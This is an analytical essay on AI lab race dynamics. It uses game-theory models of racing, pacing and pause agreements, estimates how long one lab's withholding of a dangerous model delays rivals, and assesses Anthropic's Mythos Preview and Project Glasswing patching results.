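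The count also leaves out labs that quietly keep a model for internal use, as Anthropic did with Model 2, unless they later say so. This makes matching look rarer than it is. The count may wrongly include labs that cancelled a model because it was expensive or disappointing and described the decision as caution, which would make matching look more common than it is.

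## When matching restraint pays: models of the race

Because there are so few past cases, a leader can also ask whether a rival would gain by matching its restraint. One way to work this out is game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Two labs and one dangerous model

Suppose two labs have each finished an equally dangerous model. If both withhold it, each earns 4 from its older models. If both release, they split the market as before and each still earns 4. If only one releases, it takes customers from the other and earns 6, leaving the other with 2. The first release also does damage that costs both labs money, through attacks on their systems, lawsuits and stricter laws. A second release adds no damage, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model already can.

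The table shows one lab's payoff when the damage costs each lab 1 and when it costs each lab 3.

| This lab's choice | Damage 1, rival withholds | Damage 1, rival releases | Damage 3, rival withholds | Damage 3, rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Release | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

When the damage costs each lab 1, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by releasing whatever its rival does, getting 5 instead of 4 if the rival withholds and 3 instead of 1 if the rival releases, yet both would be better off if both withheld. When the damage costs each lab 3, they face a coordination problem, in which each prefers to do whatever the other does. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem once the damage exceeds 2, the extra sales a lab gets by releasing alone.

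In the coordination problem, a leader can change the outcome just by withholding its model where the rival can see it, provided the rival believes the leader will keep withholding. With these payoffs, the rival does better to withhold its own model if it thinks the leader is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a rival that sees the leader withhold its model still earns more by releasing its own, so it has reason to match the leader only if the leader can respond to a release. If the payoffs are monthly, a rival that releases first gains 1 for every month until the leader releases too, then loses 1 for every further month that both would otherwise have withheld. A leader with a finished model can respond within days, and would want to, since it earns 3 by releasing and 1 by holding out. A rival that expects the restraint to last a long time therefore has little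 to gain by releasing first. A fixed end date weakens the threat of a response, because near the end the rival has little left to lose. A lab that has promised to withhold its model until the safeguards work can't make that threat at all.

A leader's restraint may also change what a rival believes about the danger. A lab that gives up sales worth 2 presumably expects releasing the model to cause more than 2 in damage, unless it is seeking publicity.

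*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs that people who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence often assume. They treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice for both sides. The paper argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and that the rewards may be smaller than they look. If so, the real situation may be closer to a coordination problem, though labs that believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma will still race.

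### Early work on racing and cooperation

Many later models build on ideas from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. Armstrong and his colleagues found that extra teams and greater enmity between teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also rises as teams learn more about one another. For example, a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting a few corners could put it ahead.

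Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make companies more willing to cooperate. All three then worked at OpenAI. They identified five conditions:

- The developers trust one another.
- They gain a lot if all of them cooperate.
- A developer loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A developer gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation.
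- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A leader can improve the third condition on its own. In the payoff table with damage of 1, a lab's payoff falls from 4 to 1 if it alone withholds its model. Selling limited access to vetted customers recovers some of that loss, which makes it easier for the lab to withhold first.

Askell and colleagues also warn that assuming companies care only about profit can be self-fulfilling. A leader that thinks its rivals will never match its restraint has little reason to hold a model back, and if it doesn't, its rivals have less reason to hold back theirs.

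### Racing and pacing under a shared hazard

In the payoff tables, each lab makes one choice. Real labs can speed up and slow down as they watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study this case and ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without a government's help. Their model has four parts:

- Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is its starting level plus everything it has added since.
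- A safety threshold marks how much capability safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.
- While the better firm is above the threshold, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk stays level or grows as that firm gets further above the threshold.
- A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate, β.

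Racing means developing at speed 1. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk.

Suppose g is 0.5, α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, with time in years. A year of racing raises a firm's profits by 49%, and a year of racing by its rival cuts them by 18%. If both race, each firm's profits grow by 22% a year.

What they do depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, changing one. An effective hazard of 0.1 a year means a chance of disaster of about 9.5% in a year. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

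1. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, or 0.2. If both pace, profits grow at half that rate. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.1, and is worth the risk when the effective hazard is lower than that. A firm can secure this racing payoff on its own, because its rival can't go faster than it does, so nothing will keep it pacing.
2. If the rival will race whatever happens, a firm that slows to the safe pace gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 0.2. When the effective hazard is higher than that, a leader on the threshold gains by pacing for a while even though its rival does not.

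| Effective hazard per year | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing only |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.2 | Pacing only |

These results apply to firms that respond only to current capabilities and the threshold. Below 0.1, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and slowing down would benefit only other people. Between 0.1 and 0.2, they have a coordination problem, because both prefer pacing but each will race if it expects the other to.

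In this model, when the leader slows down, the follower keeps racing until it catches up. Both firms pace only after that. The follower's racing adds no risk in the meantime, because the hazard depends only on the firm that is ahead. So if a real leader sees a follower continue at full speed, it can't conclude that the follower will never match its restraint, but it will find out only after it has lost its lead.

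In an example with different numbers, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small because the leader still gets a safe period while the follower catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster or firms care more about the future. But if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader may keep racing. A pause would then expose it to the hazard for a long time, because existing models remain dangerous until safety research catches up.

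### When progress is hidden

A firm can respond to a rival's speed only after learning of it. In a second version of the model, a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time, then becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races during that time builds a lead, which it keeps even if its rival then races too. If g is 0.5 and progress stays hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of racing.

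The same two cutoffs apply. With g at 0.5, α at 0.4 and β at 0.2, the firms never sustain joint pacing below an effective hazard of 0.1. At 0.2 or above, they can sustain it however long progress stays hidden. Between those values, as long as the actual hazard always stays below 0.2, they can sustain it only if progress becomes public soon enough. The table gives the longest delay that still allows pacing, calculated from the paper's formula for a constant hazard above the threshold and a discount rate of 0.3 a year.

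| Effective hazard per year | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 6 months |
| 0.12 | 13 months |
| 0.15 | 3.1 years |
| 0.19 | 10 years |

In this example, a 105-day delay like Mythos Preview's would prevent pacing only if the effective hazard were between 0.1 and about 0.106. Hidden progress is therefore a smaller obstacle to pacing here than uncertainty about the hazard.

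The example probably understates the problem, though. In the example, firms always learn of a secret advance by a known date, but some real internal models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, never go on sale. Hidden models in the example also do nothing until they are released, while a real lab can use them to speed up its research.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking internal progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but the teams in their older model choose their safety level only once, so they can use what they learn about rivals only to decide how much risk to take. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a rival that breaks away, and they need information to do so. Transparency is therefore more likely to support restraint when labs have agreed on a pace and can respond to a breach.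 Without such an agreement, publishing a lab's exact position may mainly show its rivals how fast they have to go.

### Why rivals slow only part of the way

Gan, who built the catch-up model, also models competition between three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and keeps to that share from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. When each lab chooses for itself, it spends 50%, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximises the labs' combined payoff would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%.

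The two outcomes are so far apart because a lab acting alone requires a much larger reduction in hazard before it will delay. Under the common rule, the labs wait another month if doing so lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving their profits later. A racing lab waits only if the reduction is about 8.3 points. Of the difference, 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The other 7.5 come from competition for customers, in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

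Gan set the strength of this contest so that racing labs would choose 50%, rather than estimating it from market data. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce that race, but it isn't evidence that labs will race that fast. With a 25% risk, the common rule would allow more research, and by the paper's formula the period would last about 48 months instead of 69. Gan's argument for a common rule would still hold.

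The next table shows what happens when one lab holds back and its two rivals choose their best response. Without restraint, all three labs spend 50% and the risk is 75%.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's share | Risk if only one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even when one lab almost stops its research, its rivals cut theirs by less than a third. This reduces risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

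When one lab slows down, each rival has a better chance of winning the market and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But the race also becomes closer to a two-way contest, in which extra speed is more likely to decide the winner, and that is a reason to speed up. Which effect is stronger depends on how large the prize is compared with what a lab keeps if it loses. With three labs, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than three times what a losing lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is less. In Gan's main example the prize is exactly three times as large, so rivals don't react to slight restraint but do slow down when a lab cuts back sharply.

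These labs also choose their research shares once and can't respond to each other later. Rivals would give this partial response if no lab expected its restraint to be returned. If labs can watch each other and adjust, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, full matching becomes possible when pacing is better for both.

Requiring more safety work doesn't end the race in Gan's model. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most they could then spend. The risk would still fall, but only to about 54%. For the same reason, the model predicts that the White House accord, which covers audits but not speed, won't slow development.

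Under complete openness, with every lab publishing its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. This result depends on publication being instant and complete. The model also covers only the danger of an AI escaping its developers' control, and leaves out the harm people could do with published methods or models. The result therefore doesn't give a lab a reason to publish a model that it is withholding because the model is good at hacking.

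### Agreements that run out of time

In Gan's model of agreements, two countries, a leader and a follower, consider pausing together. After agreeing, each can pause as promised or secretly continue. The table shows one country's payoff, excluding the cost of monitoring.

| This country's choice | Other country pauses | Other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

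This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an unmonitored agreement would fail. Monitoring can save it if a country that discovers cheating still has time to restart its own programme. The time available is the response window. For the leader, it is the time the follower would need to catch up in secret, less any delay in restarting. The condition for an agreement follows in four steps:

1. If monitors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month and the response window is w months, a cheat escapes discovery with probability e^(−mw).
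2. A cheat that escapes gets 3.2. One that is caught ends up in an open race and gets 1.0.
3. Keeping the agreement pays 2.5. Cheating is no better if the chance of escape is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%, which means that m × w must be at least 0.383.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause. So m can be at most 0.056, and the window must be at least 6.9 months.

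To deter a country that weighs the payoffs as the model assumes, monitors therefore need only a 32% chance of catching any cheating in time. But a country that cheated anyway would probably succeed.

The window shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's models improve, because both countries keep installing chips. A secret project that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year in, and 5.7 months if it started two years in. The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could never begin if monitoring cost twice as much.

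Leading American labs are closer to one another than the two countries in this example are, which makes a joint pause harder. A follower with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, which is less than 6.9 months, so monitoring would have to be much cheaper for such an agreement to start.

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan made up for illustration. When the model instead uses the risks from its own 75% scenario, an agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart even after catching the follower cheating, and the follower would know it. The shrinking window is more reliable than the dates, because it requires only that computing power keeps growing while capabilities stay fixed.

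### From development speed to release

These models mainly address how fast labs develop AI systems, not whether they release the ones they finish. In Fudenberg and Koh's hidden-progress model, every finished system goes on sale after a fixed delay, so labs can't withhold one. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the labs' payoffs exclude revenue from customers during the race, which is most of what a lab gives up by withholding a system.

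The reasoning about responses does apply here, and it supports agreements on release. Releases are public, and a rival with a finished model can release its own the same day, so such an agreement needs neither inspectors nor a long response window. But it would leave the labs free to use the withheld models in their own research.

#### When outsiders bear the harm

In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a catastrophe ruins the labs themselves, but the hacking attacks that worried Anthropic would mostly harm others, such as hospitals, banks and their customers. Suppose a release does damage worth 3 for each lab, but outsiders bear two-thirds of it. Each lab then counts a loss of only 1, and the coordination problem in the first payoff table becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

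Fudenberg and Koh's model changes in the same way. If incidents could recur, and each destroyed a tenth of both firms' profits instead of all of them, an average of one incident every two years would give an effective hazard of only 0.05. The firms would then race, given the numbers used above.

Askell and colleagues expect companies to do too little to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, unless liability or regulation makes them pay for it. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in to make it pay for such harm. If the lawsuit succeeds, other labs will have a stronger reason to hold back models that could cause similar damage, whether or not the leader holds back first.

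#### When labs disagree about the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms agree on the hazard. If one firm instead estimated it at 0.25 a year and the other at 0.05, the firm with the lower estimate would race. Once it was ahead, its capability would determine the risk to both, and the other firm could no longer make anyone safer by slowing down.

Disagreement about how much damage a release would do matters more as the number of labs grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome even if all of them are trying to act responsibly. Suppose four labs estimate the damage from a release at 1.8, 2.6, 3.1 and 3.5, and each would gain 2 in sales by releasing alone. Only the first lab wants to release, because only its estimate is below 2. But once it does, the dangerous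 capability is available to everyone, and the other three gain nothing by withholding.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a similar result for competitors who disagree about the value of winning. They all end up acting equally recklessly, and the most reckless one alone determines which levels of risk they can sustain. A leader trying to predict whether others will match its restraint should therefore study the least cautious lab with a comparable model, even if most of the others are careful.

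Theory is less clear about whether additional competitors make the existing ones more reckless. In Gan's main model, labs use 11% of their computing power for research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three and 95%, the maximum, when there are four. Polborn finds instead that danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, but further ones make everyone less reckless. Gan's result also depends on how much danger each new lab adds. Under a different assumption, labs can use a smaller share of their computing power for research as more labs join.

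#### When a follower wants the leader's customers

The labs are equals in the first payoff table, but a follower with few customers may gain much more from a release. Suppose it earns 1 while both labs withhold and 5 if it releases alone. If the damage reduces its payoff by 3, it still ends up with 2, so it releases even though the leader is holding back. The leader's restraint makes releasing more tempting, because the follower can then offer the best model on the market.

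The leader may still be able to deter the follower from releasing by threatening to release as well. If the follower would earn only 3 in sales with both models available, the damage would leave it with nothing, and it would do better to keep waiting. But if its model is so much cheaper than the leader's that it would earn 5 whether or not the leader releases, the threat has no effect. An open-weight developer may be in this position, since its model can still attract users who want to run a model themselves, even after the leader's goes on sale.

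## How much time one lab's withholding buys

To estimate how long withholding a model will keep an equivalent off the market, the leader adds each rival's development lag to the time that rival is likely to withhold its own model. The smallest sum sets the delay:

delay = lowest value, across all rivals, of (development lag + time that rival withholds)

The delay starts on the day the leader finishes its model, and the formula assumes that the leader doesn't release first. If the leader would have spent a month preparing a launch anyway, withholding causes a month less delay.

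### An example with three rivals

Suppose rival A is two months behind, B five and C eight. Each withholds its model for six months with probability 0.7 and otherwise releases it at once. If none withholds, A's release ends the delay after two months. If all three do, A's release ends it after eight months. The table shows what happens if they decide independently.

| What the rivals do | Probability | Delay |
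|---|---|---|
| A releases at once | 30% | 2 months |
| A withholds, B releases at once | 21% | 5 months |
| A and B both withhold | 49% | 8 months |

The expected delay is 5.6 months. C doesn't affect it, because A's model comes out within eight months and C can't release before then.

If the three always make the same choice, perhaps because of a single law or accident, the expected delay rises to 6.2 months, since B no longer releases while A withholds. Either average is a poor basis for a promise. With independent choices, a leader that promised defenders 5.6 months would deliver less than that about half the time.

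The next table changes only A's lag.

| A's lag | No rival withholds | Independent choices | All choose alike | All withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 1 month | 1 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 2 months | 2 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 8 |
| 4 months | 4 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 10 |

If the leader thinks A is two months behind but A is really one month behind, the expected delay falls by 0.8 months when the labs choose independently. The same mistake about B reduces it by only 0.2 months.

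The leader also needs to know which rival is least likely to withhold. Suppose two of the three rivals always withhold and the third withholds with probability 0.1, which keeps the average probability at 0.7. The expected delay is 2.6 months if the rival that rarely withholds is A, 5.3 months if it is B and 8 months if it is C.

The probability of 0.7 is an illustration. The four cases from 2026 are compatible with a matching rate from 7% to 93%, which gives an expected delay of 2.2 to 7.4 months if rivals choose independently. Rivals may also withhold for less than the assumed six months, since Fable 5 came out nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. If they withheld for two months, the expected delay would be 3.4 months.

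### The unilateralist's curse

The expected delay is shorter when more rivals are the same distance behind, because it is less likely that all of them will withhold. It is 6.2 months with one rival two months behind, 4.1 months with three such rivals deciding independently, and 3.0 months with five.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies a similar problem, in which the least cautious member of a group decides for everyone. It shows that the group acts too often even if its members' estimates are right on average. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

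Let V be the true value of an action, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N agents sees V plus a random error of its own and acts if the total is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one agent takes a harmful action is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose releasing a model has a value of −1, and each lab's estimate of that value has an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single lab would wrongly release the model 16% of the time. With four labs, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

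The analogy works best for labs that have finished equivalent models, judge the danger separately and would publish the parameters, because nobody can undo a mistaken release once the parameters are public. It is weaker for closed labs, which can withdraw a hosted model.

The analogy fails because labs have commercial motives. Bostrom and colleagues assume that all agents act for the common good and that an action is worth the same whoever takes it, but a lab that releases a model gets the sales. It may therefore release a model it knows is harmful on balance, and better information about the danger wouldn't stop it.

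In the model, all the agents can also act already, while an optimistic lab has no influence until it has built a comparable AI system. Even if C were certain that a release was safe, the delay in the three-rival example wouldn't change. Labs' errors aren't independent either, because labs run similar tests and hear about the same accidents. Shared errors make it less likely that one lab releases while the others hold back, but if every lab underestimates the danger, they may all release.

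Agents who know about the curse can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before they act. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each agent should require an estimate above 0.54 when there are two agents and above 1 when there are four. They also suggest a majority vote, or a rule that each agent acts only if it thinks a majority would agree. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also argues that the curse doesn't afflict every group of agents, since rational ones can allow for it. A lab that corrected for the curse would treat the leader's decision to withhold as evidence that its own view of the danger is too optimistic.

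Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour such deference. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may better remember the cases where acting alone turned out well, and that the curse may have usefully offset a strong social pressure to conform. The second reply doesn't do much to justify an AI lab acting alone to release a model, because commercial pressure already pushes it towards release.

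### What Project Glasswing achieved

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, is the best evidence of how much defenders can do with a delay.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit.

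Anthropic gave few details of its partners' repairs, to avoid putting their users at risk. It has published more about the open-source projects it scanned itself. The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and the Cloud Security Alliance, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
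| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws by November and confirmed 94% of them as real. That rate makes the findings look more useful than they are because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

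*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is much more critical. VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, and just 15 of them were new since September. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because the dashboard lists 629 and VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic.

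VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of those 442 flaws, and it doubts that the flaws were ever very dangerous. But we would also expect few attacks if defenders repaired the flaws before attackers could find them. To tell which explanation is right, we would need a comparable set of flaws that nobody reported early.

Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. The ledger's jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, is therefore not evidence for VulnCheck's suggestion that other people were finding the flaws first. VulnCheck had better evidence for this in June. Maintainers had patched several flaws before Anthropic reported them, and the security firm AISLE had found and fixed one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic's report. Withholding Mythos Preview did little to hide flaws that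 others could already find.

The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models do and objecting that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. Mozilla's results are evidence against his first claim, at least when Mythos Preview is compared with the model Mozilla had used before.

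### Whether the delay was long enough

After someone finds a flaw, people still have to confirm it, write a patch and install it. Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average could not yet include the slowest repairs. By convention, finders publish the details of a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Patching a flaw in two weeks and then giving users time to update therefore takes about 59 days.

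GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was long enough to write an average patch but left users almost no time to install it. Anthropic's own Fable 5 followed after 63 days, though with filters against hacking. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters after about 143 days, which covers the full 90 days for flaws reported to maintainers by the end of May. About two-thirds of the reports on the November dashboard went out after 22 May, so most of those were too late to get the full 90 days.

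Maintainers were also falling further behind. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 650 open-source flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws still open. Many are minor, and maintainers can fix the worst first, but another month before attackers had an equivalent model would have allowed only about 100 more patches in these projects.

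Part of the delay comes before maintainers hear of a flaw. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human checking as the bottleneck. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends unchecked findings to projects that ask for them.

Early results from Anthropic's scanner vary widely. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 high and critical findings from an early version and rejected one. An OpenSSL engineer said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. But Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes a single email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of which Anthropic itself rated low in severity. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the first 34 reports they published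 and confirmed six. Unchecked reports reach maintainers sooner, but can use up time they need for serious flaws.

Companies can move faster when they fix their own code. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could pay to use, so at least some of the repair work didn't depend on early access to Mythos Preview. Withholding Mythos Preview added time in which attackers lacked the stronger model.

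In the three-rival example, a two-month delay is just enough to repair and update software whose flaws are found in the first day or two. An eight-month delay covers the 90-day window for any flaw reported in the first five months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and distributing the patches. That shift would make a short delay more useful.

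### What withholding costs

While a lab holds back a better model, ordinary users go without it. Mythos Preview was also stronger than Anthropic's earlier models at programming and research, but even the partners could use it only for security. Some security experts and open-source developers argue that the world would be safer if every defender had the model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*).

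Anthropic has since answered part of that objection. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code. They get a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic also put $35 million of credits into open-source security, though TNW points out that "credits are not maintainers", so a project with nobody to review patches gains little. None of this helps someone who wanted the model for chemistry or accounting, who still has to wait until a version with safeguards goes on sale.

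Anthropic decided whose software became safer first when it chose its partners. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan how striking it was to depend on a few private actors "who aren't accountable to the public". Europe got access only after a standoff, according to TNW. Mint notes that Glasswing could also close unknown flaws that American agencies hoard to use against adversaries.

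Anthropic briefed US officials early and later admitted many more organisations, but it still decides who gets access. A general release would have given attackers the same power, so this objection is a better argument for letting a public body choose the partners than for releasing the model.

A store of unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to come from the US National Security Agency, and attackers later used some of the code in WannaCry, one of the most damaging attacks in recent history. Anthropic's ledger shows only a coded fingerprint of each flaw until the disclosure window closes. This hides the details from the ledger's readers but wouldn't stop someone who broke into the company from stealing them.

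Withholding a model can also widen the leader's hidden lead, because its researchers keep using the model, and only limits on that internal use would slow the lead's growth. Publishing test results makes the lead a little easier to see. Anthropic did this in the system card for Mythos Preview, the first it had issued for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

Finally, customers who can't buy a careful lab's best model may buy from a less careful lab, which can spend the extra revenue on chips. If they instead go to a rival with similar safeguards, Anthropic loses money but the public is no less safe. Mint considers OpenAI's and Google's release policies sensible and worries more about open-source labs, particularly Chinese ones.

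Anthropic also kept some of its sales. It was selling Opus 4.7, and it planned to charge Glasswing's participants five times the price of Opus once their free use ran out. Its annualised revenue had just reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. A follower with weaker sales would find nine weeks of withholding much harder to afford.
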